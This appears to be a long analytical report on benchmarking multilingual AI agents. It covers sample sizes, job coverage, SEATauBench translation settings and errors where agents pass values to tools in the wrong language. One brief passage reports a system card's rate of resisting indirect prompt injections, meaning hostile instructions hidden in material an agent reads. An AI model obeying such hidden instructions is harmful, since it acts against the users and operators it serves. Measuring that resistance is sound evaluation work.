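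A language needs roughly 100 independent tasks for a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and nearly 400 for a margin of 5 points. A good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two models also requires about 400 tasks per model, or fewer if both attempt the same tasks. At Swahili's current share, a test set would need about 58,000 tasks to include 96 in Swahili. Writing 100 Swahili tasks would take far less work than scaling up the whole benchmark. Running the three existing Swahili tasks a hundred times each would show how reliably the agent does those three tasks, but not how well it does others.

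A statistical model can narrow the interval by assuming that the Swahili score is probably close to the scores in other languages. This is useful when no more data is available, but the narrower interval then comes largely from the assumption. With a low-resource language, the evaluator is trying to find out whether that assumption is true, because agents may well score lower in it than in the others.

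### The kind of work is another weight

A test can also differ from its users' needs in ways other than language and country. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to the US labour market. It uses O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities each involves, and official figures on employment and pay. GPT-5 matched each sampled task to one or more of the database's job families and skills. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, and the agreement rates were 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for skills.

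Wang and colleagues found that most of the tasks, mainly programming, fall under computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management work accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%. They estimate that between 70% and 88% of the work in those three fields is digital, so agents' inability to do physical jobs doesn't explain the shortage of examples. They think benchmark authors favour work that is easy to specify and to check automatically.

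A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover more kinds of work. WebShop, an online-shopping test, has 12,251 tasks but covers only two of the 23 job families. GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, covers 11 with 220 tasks. Translating a test adds languages but not kinds of work, so DeepPlanning still covers only one job family after BabelArena translated it into 23 languages.

The overall shares in this study also depend on how Wang and colleagues sampled the benchmarks. To save computing costs, they sampled the larger ones, many down to 300 tasks, so WorkArena, with 16,833 tasks, counts about as much as OfficeBench, which has 300. This weighting is sensible for describing the variety of benchmarks.

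Employment shares are also not the right target for everyone. Programmers use agents more than most people do, and Stein classified two-thirds of MCP tools as software and other IT work. A benchmark full of programming tasks may therefore represent current users of agents fairly well but the workforce badly. For a company, the better target is its own mix of requests, as with languages.

The study compares benchmarks with job descriptions, employment figures and wages from the US, so a benchmark that matched the US distribution of jobs perfectly could still fit Kenya poorly. Farming and small trade employ a much larger share of people in Kenya or Indonesia than in the US, and a common Kenyan job such as mobile-money agent has no close American equivalent. Jobs with the same title can also involve different work, as when an accountant files taxes under another country's law. A Kenyan evaluator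 could repeat the method with a national labour survey and local job descriptions.

Correcting for both language and type of work leaves little data for each combination. The International Tool Calling dataset has 29 languages and 20 categories of tool, which makes 580 combinations. Its test set has an average of three tasks per combination, but most of those tasks are in English or Chinese, so a large share of the combinations must have none. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent handles banking in Swahili will have to write tasks for it.

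The two kinds of skew may also interact. Program code looks much the same whatever language the programmer speaks, so switching to Thai may lower an agent's score less on programming tasks than on legal ones. If so, a benchmark with mostly programming tasks will understate the language gap for other kinds of work. Wang and colleagues did not look at the language of the tasks, so their results don't show whether this happens.

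### What model developers publish

The documents that developers publish with new models often include multilingual results, where a buyer might look for scores by language. These results are usually for answering questions rather than using tools.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has a section on multilingual performance with two tests of exam-style questions, GMMLU in many languages and MILU in Indian languages. The agent tests, which include OSWorld 2.0 for using a computer, Toolathlon Verified for using tools and AutomationBench, are in other sections. SWE-bench Multilingual is also an agent test, but its languages are programming languages. Anthropic's warning that "output quality varies by language" is fair, but it doesn't give a buyer a number to put into the formula. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026),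 the launch page for the next version, has sections on coding, cybersecurity, science and safety, but none on languages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down its test results on unsafe requests and hostile instructions by type of harm and type of attack, but not by language. The model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. A Thai company can't tell from this average whether the model resists hidden instructions in Thai equally well.

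OpenAI also has a Swahili version of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. It says the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. None of these tests measures work in Swahili. The scores may be a good sign of general ability, but readers of the Swahili page could easily take them to show how well the agent will handle a request in Swahili.

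*Jais 3* comes closest to what a buyer needs, though only for Arabic. The developers trained the models to use tools and edit files while communicating in Arabic, and their evaluation of agents includes a new Arabic benchmark for processing files. They released their evaluation code, so others can run the same tests on competing models. They point out that open agentic models are benchmarked mostly in English, and that better knowledge of Arabic doesn't by itself show that a model can call tools reliably in Arabic.

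The same report shows why a list of supported languages is a poor substitute for scores. Alibaba's Qwen family went from 119 supported languages and dialects in Qwen3 to 201 in Qwen3.5. Yet on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam test, Qwen3-32B scored 6.9 points lower in Arabic than in English. The gap was 7.8 points for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 14.7 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Newer models have replaced all three, so these measurements are out of date.

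When only exam results exist, the gap between two languages' exam scores may be a poor estimate of the gap in an agent's performance. It could be far too small. Suppose a task has five steps, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time in English and 90% in Arabic. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent solves 77% of tasks in English and 59% in Arabic, so a 5-point gap per step becomes an 18-point gap per task. The exam gap could also be too large, because an agent can notice an error message and try again, or look up a fact that it would have got wrong in an exam. And if the tool descriptions are in English, only part of the task depends on Arabic. *Jais 3* cites an Arabic version of the tool-use benchmark BFCL on which Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all called tools less accurately with Arabic prompts. This result is a reason to expect some gap, but it doesn't establish how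 large the gap will be.

Flawed questions can also distort the exam results. Jais 3's developers used three language models to check their 15 Arabic test sets, and removed the 5.3% of questions that all three flagged as flawed. One question gave 15 as the correct number of NATO members, although there are now 32. Errors like this can shift the score gap between a language and English by a few points if the English version of the test has fewer of them.

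### What a score report should state

Most of what a buyer needs is already in the evaluator's result files, and takes up one row per language:

- the number of tasks in the test set, and the number of different tools behind them;
- the number solved, the number of attempts per task, and a 95% interval;
- the countries and kinds of work that the tasks cover;
- which parts of the test were in the language, from the request to the tool descriptions and the grading;
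- the weights behind any overall score, and the languages with too few tasks to score separately.

An invented row for Swahili might read: "74 of 120 tasks solved, one attempt each, 95% interval 53–70%; 40 tools from Kenyan and Tanzanian banking and transport services; requests in Swahili, tool descriptions in English; weight in the overall score 4%." A bank in Nairobi could replace the 4% with its own weight, and it would know that the score doesn't cover health or government services.

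## Choose which parts of the test to put into the other language

The invented Swahili row has requests in Swahili and tool descriptions in English. That suits a Nairobi bank whose software suppliers write their documentation in English, but not a bank whose tools have Swahili documentation. An evaluator who starts from an English benchmark has to decide how much of it to translate, and the best guide is what the agent will actually see in use. For Thai, the main options are:

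| Put into Thai | Left in English | Real situation |
|---|---|---|
| The opening request | Everything else | A Thai employee gives one instruction to an agent that works in English-language software |
| The whole conversation | Tool descriptions, policies, database | A Thai customer contacts a company that uses a US-built support system |
| Tool descriptions | Conversation, policies, database | An English-speaking company connects its agent to a Thai supplier's tools |
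| All of these | Only tool names and internal codes | A Thai customer contacts a Thai company with its own system |

The policies are the company's written rules for the agent, such as when it may give a refund. MAPS uses the first option, translating only the instructions. Real deployments may not match any row exactly. A Thai bank might write its policies in Thai but buy tools with English descriptions, and the tourist in Lijiang speaks Japanese to an agent with a Chinese tool.

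### The same tasks in four settings

SEATauBench is the most direct test of how each choice affects the score. Nguyen and colleagues built it from 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, an English customer-service benchmark. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's policies and calls tools that change a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state.

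Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to translate the material into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese, which cost about $13 in model fees. They tested three agents: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent attempted every task three times. All three are well behind today's best models, so the differences between settings are more useful than the scores.

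| Setting | Mean pass@1 | Repeat-run consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in English | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Only the conversation changed | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Only the tool descriptions changed | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Everything changed | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Repeat-run consistency is pass^3 divided by pass@1, so an agent that solves few tasks can still score high if it solves the same ones every time. When every part of the test was changed, Qwen3 had the lowest pass@1 of the three agents but the highest consistency, at 0.63.

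Mean pass@1 on the fully translated versions also varied by language: 0.45 in Thai, 0.51 in Filipino and Indonesian, 0.52 in Vietnamese and 0.58 in Chinese. Consistency ranged from 0.55 in Thai to 0.68 in Chinese. Script alone doesn't explain the order, because scores were higher in Chinese than in the three languages written in Latin letters.

### How a Thai value reaches an English program

Translating a tool description can break the tool. Suppose a flight-search tool accepts `round_trip` as a trip type. If the Thai description lists ไป-กลับ instead and the agent passes that value, the tool's code, which still expects `round_trip`, won't recognise it.

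SEATauBench solves this with a layer of software between the agent and the tool. The translation process first makes a glossary that pairs each fixed English option in the tool schemas with its translation. It then uses the glossary when translating the policies, tasks and database text, so each option should have the same name everywhere. Order numbers, user names and other codes stay as they are.

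During a run, the layer shows the agent the Thai options. When the agent calls a tool, the layer replaces ไป-กลับ with `round_trip`, and the original program runs. The layer then translates the result into Thai for the agent. Before scoring, it converts the final data back to English, so the same scoring code works for all six languages.

The glossary mapping makes the languages comparable, but a real Thai tool would have no such layer. It also covers only the values in the glossary. If an agent used another Thai expression for a return trip, a human clerk would understand it, but the lookup could fail.

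In the conversation-only setting, the agent has to turn the customer's Thai words into English values. It can choose the right tool and still pass a value in the wrong language. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) calls this error argument language mismatch.

### The tool-description result mostly disappears

The 0.55 is an average over two agents, while the other settings have three, so the averages are weak evidence that Thai tool descriptions hurt performance much more than a Thai conversation does. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call the comparison descriptive.

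The missing agent matters because it was the best one. The two agents behind the 0.55 appear to be GPT-5-mini and Qwen3, which Nguyen and colleagues also used for a related experiment. These two scored 0.66 and 0.45 in English, an average of about 0.56. Kimi-K2.5's results for translated tool descriptions are in the paper's appendix, and average 0.78 over the five languages and three kinds of service. With Kimi included, the comparison looks like this:

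| Agents | English | Only tool descriptions changed | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-mini and Qwen3, average | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| All three | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Most or all of the seven-point drop therefore comes from leaving out Kimi. The drop with everything changed is more reliable, because it compares the same three agents and each lost between 9 and 14 points.

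The mixed-language experiment has a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 with tools described in a mix of languages, as might happen when an agent connects to services from different countries. The first version had three tools described in Thai and the rest in English. Later versions added three tools each in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. They report that pass@1 fell from 0.68 with English tools to 0.55 across the mixed versions, and that adding more languages after the first made little difference.

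The 0.68 is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the two agents scored 0.66 and 0.45 in English, an average of about 0.56. Compared with that average, the mixed-language tools lowered the score by almost nothing. This fits the detailed results, in which Qwen3, for example, solved about 60% of the retail tasks with three Thai tools and 59% in English. The finding that a second, third or fourth language adds little harm may well be right, but the initial 13-point drop should not be quoted without this caveat.

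### Full translation hits retail hardest

Qwen3's entire drop in score when everything was translated came from retail tasks, its best area in English. Its retail pass@1 was 0.59 in English, about 0.57 when only the conversation was translated, and 0.25 when everything was. Outside retail, it did slightly better with everything translated than in English.

In the fully translated setting, the other two agents also scored lowest in retail, GPT-5-mini at 0.51 and Kimi at 0.48. But Kimi's decline was broader. It lost about 16 points in retail and about 17 in the other two areas combined, compared with the setting where only the tool descriptions changed.

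A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reviewed GPT-5-mini's runs and labelled the errors. In the retail tasks, it found eight serious errors in argument values across 342 English runs. For the other languages, it found an average of seven per language when only the conversation was in that language, seven when only the tool descriptions were, and 41 when everything was. There was no comparable increase in the airline or telecom tasks.

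One possible cause is the translated shop database. If the same product or option has different names in two places, an agent can copy a name correctly and still pass a value that matches nothing. Nguyen and colleagues approved 2,894 corrections to the translations after the experiments, so the published scores come from the uncorrected version. They checked the corrected release and found no remaining mismatches in product names or options. Native speakers had reviewed between 167 and 254 pieces of text in each language and found no more than two major errors in any language. This suggests the translations were mostly sound individually, but such a review can easily miss inconsistent names because each one can look fine by itself. Rerunning the retail tasks on the corrected release would show how much of the loss remains.

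The share of tasks that no agent solved gives a rough limit on another kind of damage. Three agents tried each task three times. In English, at least one attempt succeeded on 92% of airline tasks, 95.6% of retail tasks and all telecom tasks. In Indonesian, the figures were 82%, 82.5% and 95.6%. Averaged over the three areas, the share of unsolved tasks was about 9 percentage points higher in Indonesian than in English, and about 7 points higher in Thai.

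If translation had made all those extra tasks impossible, that would explain at most 9 of the 11 points lost in Indonesian, but only about 7 of the 17 lost in Thai. Most of the Thai loss must therefore come from tasks that some agent solved at least once, although a bad translation can also make a task harder without making it impossible. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 16 tasks that agents solved in English but not in translation. They mainly found that agents had left out some required steps, but they don't rule out translation as a contributing cause.

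Some of the detailed results may also contain copying errors. Qwen3's fully translated telecom results are identical in Chinese and Filipino to three decimal places on all four measures. If one set is a copy, the error probably changes that language's average by only a point or so, but anyone reusing the tables should check the raw data.

### The customer changes language as well

Qwen3-235B also played the customer, and it made mistakes even in English. In the airline tasks, the model judge found customer errors serious enough to affect the outcome in 38 of 150 English runs, or 25%. The average was 29% when only the conversation was in another language and 31% when everything was. In the fully Thai version, it was 37%.

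These errors don't always lower the agent's score. The judge's category includes mistakes that made the task too easy, such as the customer giving the agent information it should have had to ask for. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the customer's unreliability may compromise their main finding. Changing only the tool descriptions largely avoids this problem because the customer still speaks English, and there the rate was 27%.

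In the airline tasks, GPT-5-mini made serious errors in 81 of 150 runs in English. This rose to an average of 94 when only the conversation was in another language, and to 88 when the tool descriptions were. By this count, changing the conversation did more harm than changing the tool descriptions. The published averages suggest the reverse, so the small loss they show from changing only the conversation also needs to be interpreted with some care.

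Agents were also most likely to switch away from the customer's language in the conversation-only setting, where the tools, policies and database were still in English. Nguyen and colleagues automatically detected the language of each turn and found that it had almost no relationship with task success, explaining only 1.4% of the variation in pass^3. The benchmark may therefore count a task as solved even if the agent cancels the right order but confirms it in English to a customer who reads only Thai. A company that plans to use English tools with Thai customers should score the language of the replies separately.

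### English as a stand-in for other languages

Running several settings in several languages is expensive, so Nguyen and colleagues examined whether one language could stand in for the rest. Pass@1 in English correlated above 0.9 with pass@1 in each of the other languages. For repeat-run consistency, the correlation with English ranged from 0.88 in Chinese to 0.49 in Thai. They recommend Filipino as the stand-in because its correlations with the other four translated languages were at least 0.91 for pass@1 and 0.85 for consistency.

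These correlations are useful for ranking agents but don't show how well an agent will do. They combine results from different agents, settings and kinds of service, whose scores vary widely. For example, Kimi averaged 0.96 on telecom tasks with translated tool descriptions, while Qwen3 averaged 0.24 on telecom tasks with translated conversations. Differences that large will produce a high correlation even if every Thai score is well below its English counterpart. The Filipino average of 0.51 would also have overestimated the Thai average by six points.

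### Arabic tool descriptions and smaller models

The strongest evidence that English tool descriptions help comes from *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026), which translated the tool-use benchmark BFCL into Arabic. It tested five open models on 14 types of task, using all eight combinations of English and Arabic for the user's request, the tool descriptions and the system instructions.

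This design gives 392 pairs of results that differ only in the language of the request. English requests did better in 350 of these pairs and Arabic ones in 10, with 32 ties. English tool descriptions did better than Arabic ones in 322 comparisons and worse in 37. The language of the system instructions mattered much less. Kubrak and colleagues report an average loss of 5–10% from Arabic requests, and performance was generally worst when both the request and the tool descriptions were in Arabic.

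The win counts show how consistent the effect is but not how large it is, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 40. The models were small by current standards, ranging from Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Most of the translation was automatic, with little human checking, so poor Arabic descriptions could explain part of the preference for English ones.

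Three differences may explain why the request language mattered so much more here than in SEATauBench. Kubrak and colleagues translated function and parameter names, whereas SEATauBench kept the tools' names in English. They also compared each tool call with a reference call, a method they acknowledge may misjudge free-form Arabic values. In SEATauBench, the score depended mainly on the final result, and an agent could recover from a misunderstanding by asking the customer again or looking something up. The larger models in SEATauBench probably also understood the other languages better.

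### Translation leaves an American shop in place

Even the fully translated version of SEATauBench changes only the language. The tasks, rules, numbers and correct outcomes are the same as in English, so a Thai-speaking customer is still dealing with what is in effect an American shop, with its prices, payment methods and returns policy. *SEA TauBench Interim*, an earlier set of slides from the project, lists "domain localization" separately from "domain translation", but the published benchmark has no separate setting for localization.

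The Thai score of 0.45 could be too high or too low as a prediction for a real Thai company. The company's staff would write their policies and product names in Thai, and their text would probably be clearer and more consistent than a machine translation of an English database. But real Thai addresses, payment services and consumer law could cause errors that the translated tasks don't test for.

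If a company's tools and policies are in English, the right test changes only the language of the conversation. In SEATauBench, that change lowered the average score by one point. If the company works entirely in Thai, the same test will probably overstate the agent's performance. Across the five languages in SEATauBench, the average score was 0.61 with only the conversation changed and 0.51 with everything changed. SEATauBench can't establish how much of this ten-point difference comes from the tool descriptions, because the policies and database change at the same time.

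### Which versions to run

An evaluator should start with the version that matches the deployment, and then add others to find out what causes a low score. For a Thai company with Thai tools, four versions are enough to separate the main causes:

| Version | Conversation | Policies and database | Tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | English | English |
| B | Thai | English | English |
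| C | Thai | Thai | English |
| D | Thai | Thai | Thai |

Comparing A with B measures the effect of changing the language of the conversation, including any change in the simulated customer. Comparing B with C measures the effect of changing the language of the policies and database, and comparing C with D does the same for the tool descriptions. SEATauBench has A, B and D but not C. The evaluator should use the same agents and tasks in every version, and report each agent separately so that a missing agent can't change the comparison.

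Version C is also a practical option for the company, because customers never see the tool descriptions. If the company controls them, it can write them in English and keep everything else in Thai. The Arabic results suggest this could help smaller models, while Kimi's results suggest stronger ones may gain nothing. If version D scores as well as C on a reasonably large set of tasks, the company can keep its Thai descriptions.

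## Check the language of the values the agent passes to tools

An agent can understand a Japanese request and pick the right tool but still fail because it fills one field with a word that the tool's code doesn't recognise. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish this error from picking the wrong tool, because the task fails either way. The two errors need different fixes, and a developer can often correct a wrong value by rewriting a tool description, without waiting for a better model.

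### One word that blocks a cancellation

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) used SEATauBench's translation process to make a Japanese version of the test. Their paper, *J-tau*, includes a customer-service run in which a Japanese customer wants to cancel an order.

| Part of the run | Content |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentence | The reason is 不要になった ("no longer needed"), please cancel |
| Tool description | In Japanese, with 不要になった as a reason for cancelling |
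| Agent's call | `cancel_pending_order(order_id="#W9348897", reason="不要になった")` |
| Result | A general "tool_error" that repeats the agent's values |
| Call that would work | `cancel_pending_order(order_id="#W9348897", reason="no longer needed")` |

The agent apologised for a system error, sent the same call again and got the same error. The error message repeated what the agent had sent but didn't list the values the code accepts, so the agent had little information to help it correct the call.

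The agent used the word in the description, so this failure was not its fault. SEATauBench's software is supposed to turn such values back into English, but evidently it didn't here. If the description had listed "no longer needed" in English, the same call would have been the agent's mistake. An evaluator therefore can't classify the error from the call alone.

A lookup with an unusable value may find nothing instead of returning an error, which makes the problem harder to notice. In the same Japanese version, customers' names stayed in English in the database but appeared in katakana, a Japanese script, in the conversation, and lookups failed. A free-text field can be worse, because it accepts anything. If an agent writes a delivery note in English for a driver who reads only Japanese, the call succeeds, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the parcel goes missing.

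Japanese conversations with English tools are common in practice, and strong recent models seem to handle them. Yano and colleagues ran their telecom tasks with the tools' descriptions, values, results and error messages in English, while the customer still spoke Japanese. This made little difference to the more capable models. In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (Emanuilov, 2025), the training conversations are in Bulgarian, but 86.7% of the 16,097 function descriptions are in English, which Emanuilov calls standard developer practice.

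### When every value has to be in English

*Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026) tested what happens when only the user's request changes language. The tasks came from BFCL, and each had a single request and several candidate tools. GPT-5 translated the requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language, and team members who speak these languages checked the translations. Tool names, input names and descriptions stayed in English. The 13 models tested ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-5.

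A call counts as correct only if the function, the input names and the values match the reference exactly. Luo and colleagues sort the failures by severity. From most to least severe, they are calls that a program can't parse, calls with a wrong function or missing inputs, values in the wrong language, and English values that don't match. Both groups of bad values are divided by meaning, so a Chinese value that means "New York" goes into a different category from one that means "Boston".

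Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, a paper that shares two authors with this one, give error rates for five of the models:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
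| Granite 4.0 Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |
| Average | 9.4% | 42.5% | 32.7% | 24.0% |

Every model did worst in Chinese, although all were trained on far more Chinese than Igbo. Luo and colleagues found that the models often copied Chinese words into the values, but did this less with Hindi and rarely with Igbo. A larger share of the Igbo errors came from misunderstanding the request. The Igbo errors (24%) are therefore harder to fix than the Chinese errors (42.5%), but an evaluator who saw only the totals would probably conclude the opposite.

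A test of this diagnosis used partly translated requests, in which the words needed for the reference values stayed in English. Language errors fell sharply. For some models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, results sometimes matched or beat those for fully English requests.

They also tried three remedies that need no retraining:

- **An instruction to pass all values in English.** This reduced the language errors in Chinese and Hindi, but models followed it inconsistently.
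- **Translating the request into English first.** This was generally the most effective, because the translator sees the whole request.
- **Translating the values after the model has written the call.** This also helped, but usually less, since a value on its own can be ambiguous.

None of them reduced error rates to the English level. In Igbo they had little effect, and sometimes increased errors, because there were few copied words to correct.

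Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. When checking translations, Luo and colleagues accepted any wording with the same meaning, so "queen-size bed" could become "a large bed" in another language. Translating that back into English gives "large bed", which fails the exact match even if the agent has done nothing wrong. They knowingly counted such cases as failures. Rewording the English requests also raised error rates substantially. For a fair comparison, a request translated into Chinese and back should therefore be compared with a reworded English request, not the original one.

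Exact matching may also explain why Granite, a much weaker model, made fewer errors than GPT-5 in English. The prompts didn't tell the models to use English values, except in the runs with the added instruction. No tool ran, so some of the "non-executable" Chinese values might have worked with a real weather or map service. Luo and colleagues state that English-only values are an assumption, and it's realistic for many tools. But the 42.5% measures how often models broke an unstated convention as well as how often they would have failed a user.

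### When values have to stay in the user's language

Chauhan and colleagues, a team at Amazon, started from the same benchmark but chose the opposite rule, that a value from the user must be in the user's language unless the tool's specification requires another. In one of their examples, a Spanish-speaking customer asks to add "pan sin gluten" to an order. The untrained model picks the right function but passes "gluten-free bread". Chauhan and colleagues count this as an error, whereas Luo and colleagues would count "pan sin gluten" as the error.

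The paper translates BFCL into Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch, and its appendix also mentions Hindi. It scores each turn in layers, and a turn passes a layer only if it has passed all the earlier ones. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B on Spanish requests, before training and after two kinds of training of similar length.

| The model has... | Before training | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
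| recognised that a call is needed | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| picked the right tool | 91.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| filled in all the required inputs | 91.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| used the expected language in the values | 52.3% | 63.8% | 74.5% |
| matched the full reference call | 32.3% | 40.4% | 51.5% |

In the "imitation" column, the model learned to reproduce reference calls (supervised fine-tuning). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight candidate calls for each request, a formula scores them, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. The formula gives low scores for missing or wrong tools and incomplete inputs. Once those are right, it averages a model judge's scores for the language of each value.

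The layers show where calls fail. Before training, the score drops by 39 points at the language check and by another 20 at the final match. The final match is more lenient than the one in Luo and colleagues' test because it accepts some values with the same meaning.

The share of failures caused by language is

(all required inputs − expected language) / (100 − full match).

This gives 58% before training and 36% after GRPO. Chauhan and colleagues report a rise from 30% to 47% and conclude that language becomes the main remaining problem. But the numerator in their formula is the expected-language score minus the full-match score, which counts calls that got the language right but failed for another reason. Their own layered scores point to the opposite conclusion.

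The ranking of the training methods depends on when training stops. When Chauhan and colleagues instead used the saved version of each model that did best on validation tasks, imitation reached 67.4% on full matches and GRPO 55.3%. Another table gives 66.9% for what appears to be the same GRPO set-up, so the two methods may be almost equal. But imitation lowered the model's score on English maths problems from 70.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO left it at 70.4%.

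Instructing the agent to keep the user's language took far fewer resources but was much less effective. It raised the language score from 52.3% to 59.9% and the share of full matches from 32.3% to 36.1%.

On a separate set of mostly unfamiliar tools, GRPO helped most with commands supplied by the user, where language accuracy rose from 44.3% to 83.6%. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 81.2% for other free text, but only from 92.3% to 94.1% for fixed options. The models had trained only on Spanish, but both methods also raised the average language score across French, Italian and Dutch from about 46% to 58%. Imitation slightly lowered the Dutch score.

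These rates don't show how common the error is in ordinary use, because Chauhan and colleagues kept only the 832 of 5,048 turns that had a translated value or on which a baseline model made a language error. If the 39-point loss holds for all 832, it amounts to about 6% of the turns in the full dataset. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 235 turns, which would give each a margin of error of up to about six points either way.

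Some of the reference values would be odd choices for a real tool. For a Spanish request to fly to Paris tomorrow, the reference call has "París" as the destination and "mañana" as the date. Most booking systems would need an airport code and a calendar date, so the English word "tomorrow" would be no better. The translation rules also require city names to stay in English, which would make "Paris" the right answer.

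### Copying the user's exact words in 52 languages

Exact copying is a stricter version of the user-language rule. *MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) turns an older collection of voice-assistant requests into function calls. It contains 47,020 requests in 52 languages, each needing a single call to one of 55 functions, such as setting an alarm or sending an email.

The values have to repeat the user's words. In the sample call for "set an alarm for nine am this week", the time is "nine am" and the date is "this week". An agent that passes "09:00" fails, even though a real alarm program might accept only that format. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that looser matching could raise scores a lot, but they kept strict matching to be consistent with BFCL.

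They tested 21 models, the newest from April 2025, and left out reasoning models. The scores are too old to say anything about current agents, but the pattern is still useful:

| Model | Right function, average | Full call correct, average | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | 78.8% | 34.1% | 57.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Anthropic) | 86.6% | 27.1% | 53.7% | 22.5% |

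Claude was better than Nova Premier at choosing functions but worse at producing the full reference call. Even in English, nearly half of Claude's calls failed. A company that wants to know whether a model understands Amharic requests would learn more from the scores for choosing functions, which were 53.4% for Nova Premier and 83.3% for Claude.

Scores rose with a second prompt that, unlike the standard one, told the models to copy the user's words. Amazon's Nova Pro went from 23.7% to 42.7%, and Claude 3 Opus from 13.0% to 35.9%. The second prompt also included an example, moved the instructions after the long list of functions and told the models not to add comments, so the gain can't all be attributed to the copying rule. Some models had been adding remarks before their calls, which the scorer treated as syntax errors.

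The languages are also hard to compare. Quality filtering left 1,952 requests in English, 185 in Hindi and 53 in Khmer. On a smaller version with about 190 requests in most languages, Nova Premier scored 57.3% in Hindi, about the same as in English, but 31.9% in Bengali. The Hindi requests may be easier, since they cover only 39 of the 55 functions, compared with 49 for Bengali.

### Set the rule for each field

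The three benchmarks use three different rules, and each would be right for some tools, depending on what the tool can use. If the bakery's catalogue is in Spanish, searching for "pan sin gluten" finds the bread and "gluten-free bread" probably finds nothing. The reverse is true if the catalogue is in English. Training a model to follow Chauhan and colleagues' rule could therefore lower its score on Luo and colleagues' test without making it any worse at understanding Spanish.

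A single tool can also need different rules for different fields:

| Type of field | Value to pass |
|---|---|
| Fixed option, such as a reason for cancelling | One of the listed options, character for character |
| Order number, account number or code | Unchanged |
| Name of a person, place or product | A spelling that the database recognises |
| Search text | The language of the catalogue, or of several if the search covers them |
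| Message or note to a person | The reader's language, which may not be the user's |
| Date, time or amount | The format in the tool's schema |

The evaluator can find out most of this by calling the tool. For the Lijiang weather task, that means trying 丽江, 麗江, "Lijiang" and the area code, and checking whether each result is for the right city. The evaluator should add every form that works to the list of accepted values. If the tool isn't available, the evaluator has to rely on its documentation, and should say so in the report.

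The rule then has to appear where the agent can see it. For one field, a description such as "Product name in Spanish, as in the catalogue" is enough. If the real tool's description is vague, the evaluator can run the test with both the original and an improved version. If the agent does much better with the improved version, it can handle the language but was guessing the convention. The company can then fix the description instead of changing models.

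The scorer needs testing before any agent runs. For each type of field, the evaluator can give it a few calls known to work, including less obvious ones such as the area code, and a few known to fail. A scorer that accepts every Japanese value because it is in the right language is as faulty as one that rejects them all. A model judge needs particular care. Chauhan and colleagues told theirs to assess only the language, so it would give full marks to a fluent Spanish value for the wrong product, and only the final match would catch the error.

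Their layers are a good format for reporting results, but for agents that work over several steps, the report should also count recoveries from errors separately from first-time successes. All three benchmarks compare a call with a reference and give the agent no chance to correct it after an error. In a live test, an agent whose first value fails may read the error message and succeed on the next call. These recoveries depend on how helpful the tool's error messages are. In the Japanese cancellation, one more line listing the accepted reasons might have been enough for the agent to correct its call.

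## Translate and adapt a benchmark without breaking it

In an agent test, the same product name may appear in the customer's request, the shop's database, the tool's reply and the answer key. If a translator uses two different words for it, the task may be impossible even if every text reads well. A translator can work on an exam question on its own, because no other text has to match its wording.

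### One backpack with two names

In an invented English task, a customer wants to exchange a blue backpack for a black one. A model translates each of the task's files into Spanish separately. It translates "backpack" as *mochila* in some places and *morral* in others, and both are good translations.

| Part of the test | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "my blue backpack" | *mochila* |
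| Database | backpack | *morral* |
| Tool reply | A search for "backpack" finds it | A search for *mochila* finds nothing |
| Answer key | The order contains a black backpack | The order contains a black *mochila* |

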